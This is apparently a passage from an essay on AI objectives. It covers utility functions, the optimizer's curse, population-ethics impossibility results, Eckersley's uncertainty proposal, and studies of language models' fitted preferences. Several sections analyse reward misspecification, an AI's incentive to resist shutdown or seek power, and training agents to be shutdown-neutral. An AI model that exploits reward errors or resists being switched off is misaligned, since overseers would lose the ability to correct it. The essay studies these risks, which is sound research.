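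We can describe the referee as maximizing utility, provided the AI ranks whole histories of the world instead of single states. It could give a score of 1 to every history in which it keeps the referee's rules and 0 to every other. This is a valid utility function, and an AI maximizing it would always keep the rules if it could. Another comment under Aird's post drew a similar distinction. It makes sense to want to move around a circle of states, as someone might want each season to follow the last, but a circular preference among entire histories is inconsistent.

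So consistency and respect for people's choices are compatible, and we can predict very little about an AI's behavior from consistency alone. It matters more whether the AI treats people's power as a limit on what it may do or as a quantity to maximize. To maximize that quantity, it might take a decision away from people today to give them more decisions later, and it would need to compare Alice's power with Bob's. The referee doesn't make such trades. But a limit is useful only if it prohibits the right things, and the second rule doesn't prohibit Alan's $88.

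### Errors in the utility function

The commenter's argument for humility relies on the claim that errors become more dangerous as an AI gets better at maximizing. The commenter says that if we add a small amount of normally distributed noise to the correct utility function, the outcome that scores best could, depending on the details, be close to the worst possible.

Let's give each outcome a true value drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI sees each value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the errors are as large as the real differences. It then picks the outcome with the highest score. On average:

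| Outcomes compared | Score of the AI's choice | True value of its choice | True value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The AI is always too optimistic, because a high score is partly luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. But the AI's choices still get better as it searches harder, and their true value is always half their score. If we shrink the errors to a tenth of this size, which is closer to a "small amount", the outcome it chooses from a million is worth 4.84, almost as much as the best.

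Normally distributed errors can still be disastrous if good outcomes are rare enough. Suppose there are a trillion outcomes, of which one is worth 1 and all the others 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The largest error among the worthless outcomes will typically be about 1.4, so a worthless outcome will look better than the good one, and the AI will pick it, about 98% of the time. The commenter's claim can therefore hold, but whether it does depends on how rare good outcomes are as well as on the errors.

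The problem gets worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extremely large ones much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true values are the same as in the first example, but each error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*. Among a million outcomes, the largest error will usually be above a million, and the second largest will usually be far behind. The true values rarely go beyond 5, so they hardly affect the choice. On average the AI does no better than by choosing at random, although a modest search would have helped a little.

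Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in 2024 for language models trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors.

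Independence is a generous assumption. The most likely mistake may be a utility function that leaves out something people care about, which would give an AI a reason to use that thing up. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which maximizing an incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much worse. Such an omission supports the commenter's argument better than random noise does.

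The referee wouldn't necessarily be safer. Suppose that each of our three people's utility is the square root of their money, so that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and that an AI mistakenly gives Alan's utility twice the weight of the others'. Starting from equal shares, this AI would impose ($60, $15, $15). The referee would impose nothing, but it would let Alan take $88. The mistaken AI would choose ($88, $1, $1) itself only if it gave Alan more than nine times the proper weight. Which is more dangerous depends on how badly we expect the AI to err and how likely someone like Alan is to try to take most of the money.

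### Keeping decisions open without majority votes

A more recent proposal shares the commenter's aim but doesn't rely on pairwise votes. It would have an AI preserve what people need to keep arguing about morality, such as survival, some freedom to act, working institutions and a minimum level of welfare. Within those limits, the AI would continue to consider many moral views and become more certain only when new arguments or experiences justified it. The scientific method is a precedent, because people could describe it long before they knew what they would discover with it.

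A minimum level of welfare handles the cases that defeat the referee. If nobody may fall below $20, Alan can't leave Betty and Chico with a dollar each, whatever third division someone thinks of. The minimum would also protect the child in Omelas. But someone has to choose it in advance, along with the institutions to preserve. According to the proposal, these choices have moral content, but people with different values may be able to agree on them more easily than on a complete ranking. The limits also have to last. Making them permanent may lock in a mistake, while letting them change freely may allow them to drift away from anything we would recognize as good.

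Such a system also has to act while people still disagree. Under the proposal, it would weight each moral view by its credibility, which again requires a way to compare one view's units with another's.

Other critics doubt that we should aim an AI at a group's will at all. There are many ways to turn the wishes of billions of people into one goal, and people disagree about which is right and about how to settle that disagreement. A cleverer AI can't discover the answer unless we first tell it what would count as an answer. These critics also warn that reasonable-sounding procedures could lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

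Suppose ten delegates bargain over an AI's goal, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides alone. Nine of them want ordinary lives, which each rates at 1. The tenth wants to torture the other nine, which they rate at −1,000. Failure to agree is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1 to each of the nine, so they would accept almost any demand that leaves them better off than that. The delegate who wants to do the most harm therefore has the strongest bargaining position. The referee at least starts from the world as it is, rather than from what a randomly chosen delegate would do.

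A more limited AI could block rival projects while people thought about these questions, but it might not give them much time. If the five permanent members of the UN Security Council controlled it jointly, and one of their governments seemed likely to fall to a movement with very different aims, the five might rush to set a permanent goal while they still agreed.

A mistake in the referee's design might be easier to undo. Rule 3 requires it to keep its power, but only as far as rule 2 allows. Under rule 2, it can block a change only when a majority prefers the status quo and no third state completes a cycle. If switching the referee off counts as a change to the world, a majority could do it at any time. A small minority probably could too, since such a third state is so easy to find.

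## A proposal for AI objectives that are unsure of their own ranking

The referee leaves some options unranked because majority preferences among them form a cycle. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) argued that an AI system should leave some comparisons open even when nobody is voting, because one person's moral judgements can also form a cycle. He applied this to any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, from autonomous weapons to software that allocates doctors' time. He thought such systems should not have a utility function.

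### A cycle about how many people should exist

Eckersley's evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a puzzle about adding people, which we can work through with three possible worlds. Welfare above 0 means that a life is worth living:

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
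|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 65 | 130,000 | 65 |

Three judgements about these worlds seem plausible:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because its total and average are both higher and everyone is equal.
3. A is better than B, because twice as many people don't make up for such a large drop in how well everyone lives.

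No weak order can contain all three. If we give up the third judgement and rank worlds by total welfare, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by average welfare avoids it but has worse results elsewhere. Adding 1,000 people at 80 to A lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people who are tortured so badly that their welfare is −500 lowers it only to 94, so adding the torture victims ranks as better.

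The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no cleverer formula will satisfy everyone. One of his theorems, which Eckersley considers a more compelling version of Parfit's puzzle, says that no complete and transitive ranking of populations can meet these four conditions:

1. Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse.
2. If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only slightly above that of the worst off.
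3. If two populations are the same size, and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
4. Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large.

To see the conflict, suppose that 1,000 people at a welfare level of 100 are a population of the kind the fourth condition requires. By the first condition, 1,000 people at 101 plus 199,000 at 1 are at least as good. By the second, if 199,000 is enough, 200,000 people at 2 are at least as good as that mixed population. By the third, 200,000 people at 3 are better than the same number at 2. But by the fourth, the original 1,000 are at least as good as the 200,000 at 3, which completes the cycle.

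Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for AI, because a machine might be able to compare different people's preferences. Such comparisons don't help here, since the table already measures everyone's welfare on one scale. Adding up the numbers removes the cycle only by rejecting the third judgement.

### Two substitutes for a utility function

One of Eckersley's substitutes is an incomplete ordering. He proves that leaving a single comparison in the cycle open is not enough, because the others settle it by transitivity, as they did with Handfield's gaps in the spectrum of pains. The system must either leave at least two of Parfit's judgements open or reject one.

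Eckersley cites a theory of John Broome's as one ordering that seems to meet this requirement. On a simple version, adding a person makes the world better only if their welfare is above some neutral level, but it is vague where that level lies. Suppose it could be anywhere from 10 to 40. We can score each world by adding up how far each person is above or below the neutral level:

| Neutral level | A | A+ | B |
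|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| 25 | 75,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
| 40 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

B beats A+ by 10,000 at every level, so the ordering keeps the second judgement. But A beats the other two worlds at some levels and loses to them at others, so the ordering leaves the first and third judgements open.

Eckersley's other substitute is a probability distribution over complete orderings. It represents uncertainty about which ordering is correct. The system might, for example, assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another.

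Impossibility theorems then limit how sure the system can be. Suppose that *n* judgements form a cycle, and that the system thinks the first is wrong with probability *q*<sub>1</sub>, the second with probability *q*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. We can derive Eckersley's limit in three steps:

1. Whichever ordering is correct, it contradicts at least one of the judgements, because no ordering contains a cycle. The probability that at least one is wrong is therefore 1.
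2. That probability can't be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *q*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 1.
3. If every one of these were below 1/*n*, they would add up to less than 1. At least one judgement must therefore be wrong with probability 1/*n* or more.

For Parfit's three judgements the limit is one in three, and for Arrhenius's four conditions it is one in four. A system can reach the limit exactly by dividing its confidence equally among *n* orderings that each reject a different judgement. Here is one way to do it for Parfit's worlds:

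| How the ordering ranks worlds | Best to worst | Probability | Judgement it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| By total welfare | B, A+, A | 1/3 | A is better than B |
| By average welfare | A, B, A+ | 1/3 | A+ is at least as good as A |
| By the number of excellent lives, then by total welfare | A+, A, B | 1/3 | B is better than A+ |

Longer cycles require much less doubt about each judgement. The spectrum from one person's agony to 4.3 billion headaches took 32 steps, and comparing its ends directly adds one more judgement. Someone could be 97% sure of each of those 33 judgements without contradicting themselves.

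Eckersley's "minimum uncertainty theorem" only rules out being nearly certain of all three judgements at once. It allows a system to be sure that we should rank worlds by total welfare, because such a system rejects the third judgement with probability 1, well above one in three. An argument for real uncertainty therefore also needs a reason not to reject one judgement completely, as someone persuaded by Michael Huemer's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion might. Eckersley's reason is that people disagree too much about which judgement to give up for it to be responsible to build one answer into a machine.

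### What the system does when it is unsure

Eckersley lists several ways a system with an incomplete ordering could act when two options are unranked. It could ask a person, do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research. It could also treat the options as equally good, although the town council example showed that this can create new cycles. He doesn't think any is ideal, but expects some to work in particular applications.

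Probabilities allow more precise rules. The system could choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. If people are available to supervise it, it could take the option most likely to be best when that option leads the next by some margin. Otherwise, it would ask them. In the table above, each world has a one-in-three chance of being best, so the system would ask.

It matters that these rules compare all the options at once. In the table, each of Parfit's three judgements has a two-in-three chance of being right, because the orderings have the same pattern as the three friends' preferences about snacks. If the system compared only two worlds at a time and moved whenever the other was probably better, it would go from A to A+, then to B, then back to A.

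Eckersley points out that human supervisors will show the same conflicts when they are asked to make a series of pairwise choices. A supervisor who sees only A and A+, then only A+ and B, and then only B and A could approve every step around the cycle. The system should therefore show all three worlds together and explain which judgement the supervisor would give up by choosing each one.

Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He thought that agents who are unsure what is right are more likely to tolerate other agents' freedom to act, and he offered two conjectures without proof. One is that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others. The other is that agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

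The second conjecture has a large exception. People who can switch off an AI threaten almost anything it might turn out to value, so they may count as that kind of threat. Uncertainty could even give the AI a reason to seek power, because computers and research time would be useful whichever ordering is correct.

### Does a single scale come back?

A system can be unsure which ordering is correct and still have a utility function. If each ordering assigns numbers to worlds, the system can multiply those numbers by the probability that the ordering is correct, add them up and maximize the result. It would then rank worlds as Harsanyi's planner ranks treatments, but with moral theories in place of patients.

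Eckersley answers that we have no sensible exchange rate between the theories. Suppose we add total welfare to 1,000 times average welfare, and A wins by 200,000 to 195,000. If both worlds had a thousand times as many people, the averages would stay the same but the totals would grow, and B would win by about 130 million to 100 million. The average would then hardly affect the result, even though our view of its importance hadn't changed.

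His own rules avoid exchange rates because they use only the probability that each option is best. But this means they ignore how much is at stake, as a vote does. They can also go wrong in the same way as elections that count only first choices. Suppose the system gives a 40% probability to ranking worlds by total welfare, 35% to ranking them by average welfare and 25% to ranking them by the number of excellent lives. B is the most likely to be best, at 40%, but there is a 60% chance that A is better than B. A system that required a lead of ten percentage points would ask for help, but one that required only three would choose B.

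The probabilities are weights too. If we swap the 40% and the 35%, A becomes the most likely to be best. Eckersley suggests learning such comparisons from many people's answers, which would give popular views more influence and raise the same questions as pooling raters' preferences. Still, a probability can change when someone finds a better argument, and a required margin prevents a tiny difference in probabilities from deciding the result. I think this makes his proposal less rigid than a fixed sum, but someone still has to choose the margin and the starting probabilities.

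A more practical worry is that the system may hardly ever act. If it needed ten very different orderings to agree, any one of them could block a decision, as in a council where each of ten members has a veto. Inaction also has consequences. If software for a health service can't decide whether to recommend funding fertility treatment, the existing policy will continue and affect how many children are born.

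### A wider case against maximizing preferences

The gaps would do less harm if a system's preferences could be complete within each task, with gaps only between tasks. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, as part of a broader criticism of AI systems that maximize preference satisfaction.

The argument starts with individual people. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If that person can't say which is better, a utility function imposes a ranking they don't have. An AI that maximizes this function might push them towards one country before they have made up their mind.

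Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents need complete preferences. One of their reasons is that an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, as the town council does. They add that many utility functions are too hard to maximize in practice, even for a very capable machine.

Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for each easy request it completes and 6 for each hard one. If it maximizes its total points, it has a reason to persuade users to make easy requests. Under the proposal, it would compare only histories in which users make the same requests at the same times. It would still prefer doing a hard task well to doing it badly, but would have no preference about which task it gets.

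For decisions that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the goal of satisfying everyone's combined preferences with standards for particular roles, which the people affected would negotiate. This helps with Eckersley's practical problem, since an assistant that books appointments doesn't need a view about population ethics. But it doesn't help a health service decide about fertility treatment, because that conflict arises within a single task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer gaps in a system's ranking at scale, and that a system with a complete ranking might be made safe in other ways, such as keeping it uncertain about its utility function.

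### Do language models already have a single ranking?

Designers might also end up with a complete ranking that they never chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

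They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers by treating the value a model puts on an outcome as varying around an average. For example, if two outcomes' averages are one unit apart and each value has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. These models usually valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

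These results show that large models' answers contain few cycles, but they are weaker evidence that the models have no gaps. A forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to report that two outcomes are incomparable. When a model kept choosing "A" whichever outcome came first, Mazeika and colleagues counted it as indifferent. This made the utility function fit better, but a model with a gap might answer the same way. Researchers could tell a gap from indifference by checking whether a small improvement to one outcome, such as an extra ten dollars, settles the model's choice, as it would if the model were indifferent.

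The most widely discussed results concerned the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about saving different numbers of people, and calculated from its answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a similar comparison, it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's.

Critics objected that these figures depend on how the question is worded. The original question was whether the model would prefer that some people from one group or some from another be saved from a terminal illness, and it didn't mention that the others would die. When one critic repeated the experiment, GPT-4o valued an atheist's life at 5.9 Christian lives. The ratio fell to 1.4 when the critic specified who would die under each option. One of the study's authors later reported that letting models reason before answering also brought the ratios much closer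 to 1.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that fitted utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, punctuation or wording. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee stable exchange rates. If a new wording shrank every difference in utility between groups by the same proportion, the correlation could stay perfect while the groups' lives came much closer to equal value.

Models' answers to moral dilemmas also depend on wording. An earlier study reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave much more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the question to remove several sources of bias and found that GPT-4o then gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time, as did the reasoning models.

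Numerical values are harder to keep consistent than rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, a payment of $20 should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so these findings don't directly contradict the results about the models' own.

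### From answers to behaviour

Consistent answers would matter much more if they guided what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether they do in seven newer models. They first repeated the preference questions, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake:

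| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A prompt urging the model to do its best, against one that didn't | 76.8% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could improve their work when someone urged them to, and the third shows that they responded to some prizes. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher.

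This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals the models pursue everywhere, but the rankings may still matter in kinds of choices the competition didn't test. For example, a model that works equally hard for every sponsor might still favour some groups if a hospital asked it to decide whom to treat.

If training tends to produce a nearly complete ranking, a developer who wants to leave gaps in it, as Eckersley proposes, will have to create them deliberately. But the ranking may have little effect outside the questions used to measure it, so changing a model's answers might not change how it acts.

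### Training an agent not to care when it stops

Researchers have begun to create one kind of gap in AI agents' preferences on purpose. An agent whose goal is to achieve as much as possible has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could achieve more by running longer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer collecting four coins in ten minutes to collecting three in ten minutes, but would have no preference between a ten-minute history and a twenty-minute one.

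It has to be a gap rather than a tie, because an extra coin in the longer history would break a tie, and the agent would again have a reason to avoid being switched off.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing histories of the same length, so the agent does best by varying how long it runs while still collecting as much as it can within each length. The team called the first neutrality and the second usefulness, scored agents on both, and concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

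A gridworld is far simpler than anything a deployed AI system would face, and an agent that doesn't mind being switched off could still do harm while it is running. Cullen and colleagues also knew in advance which comparisons they wanted the agent to leave open, whereas a designer applying Eckersley's proposal to population ethics must first decide which of Parfit's judgements to doubt.
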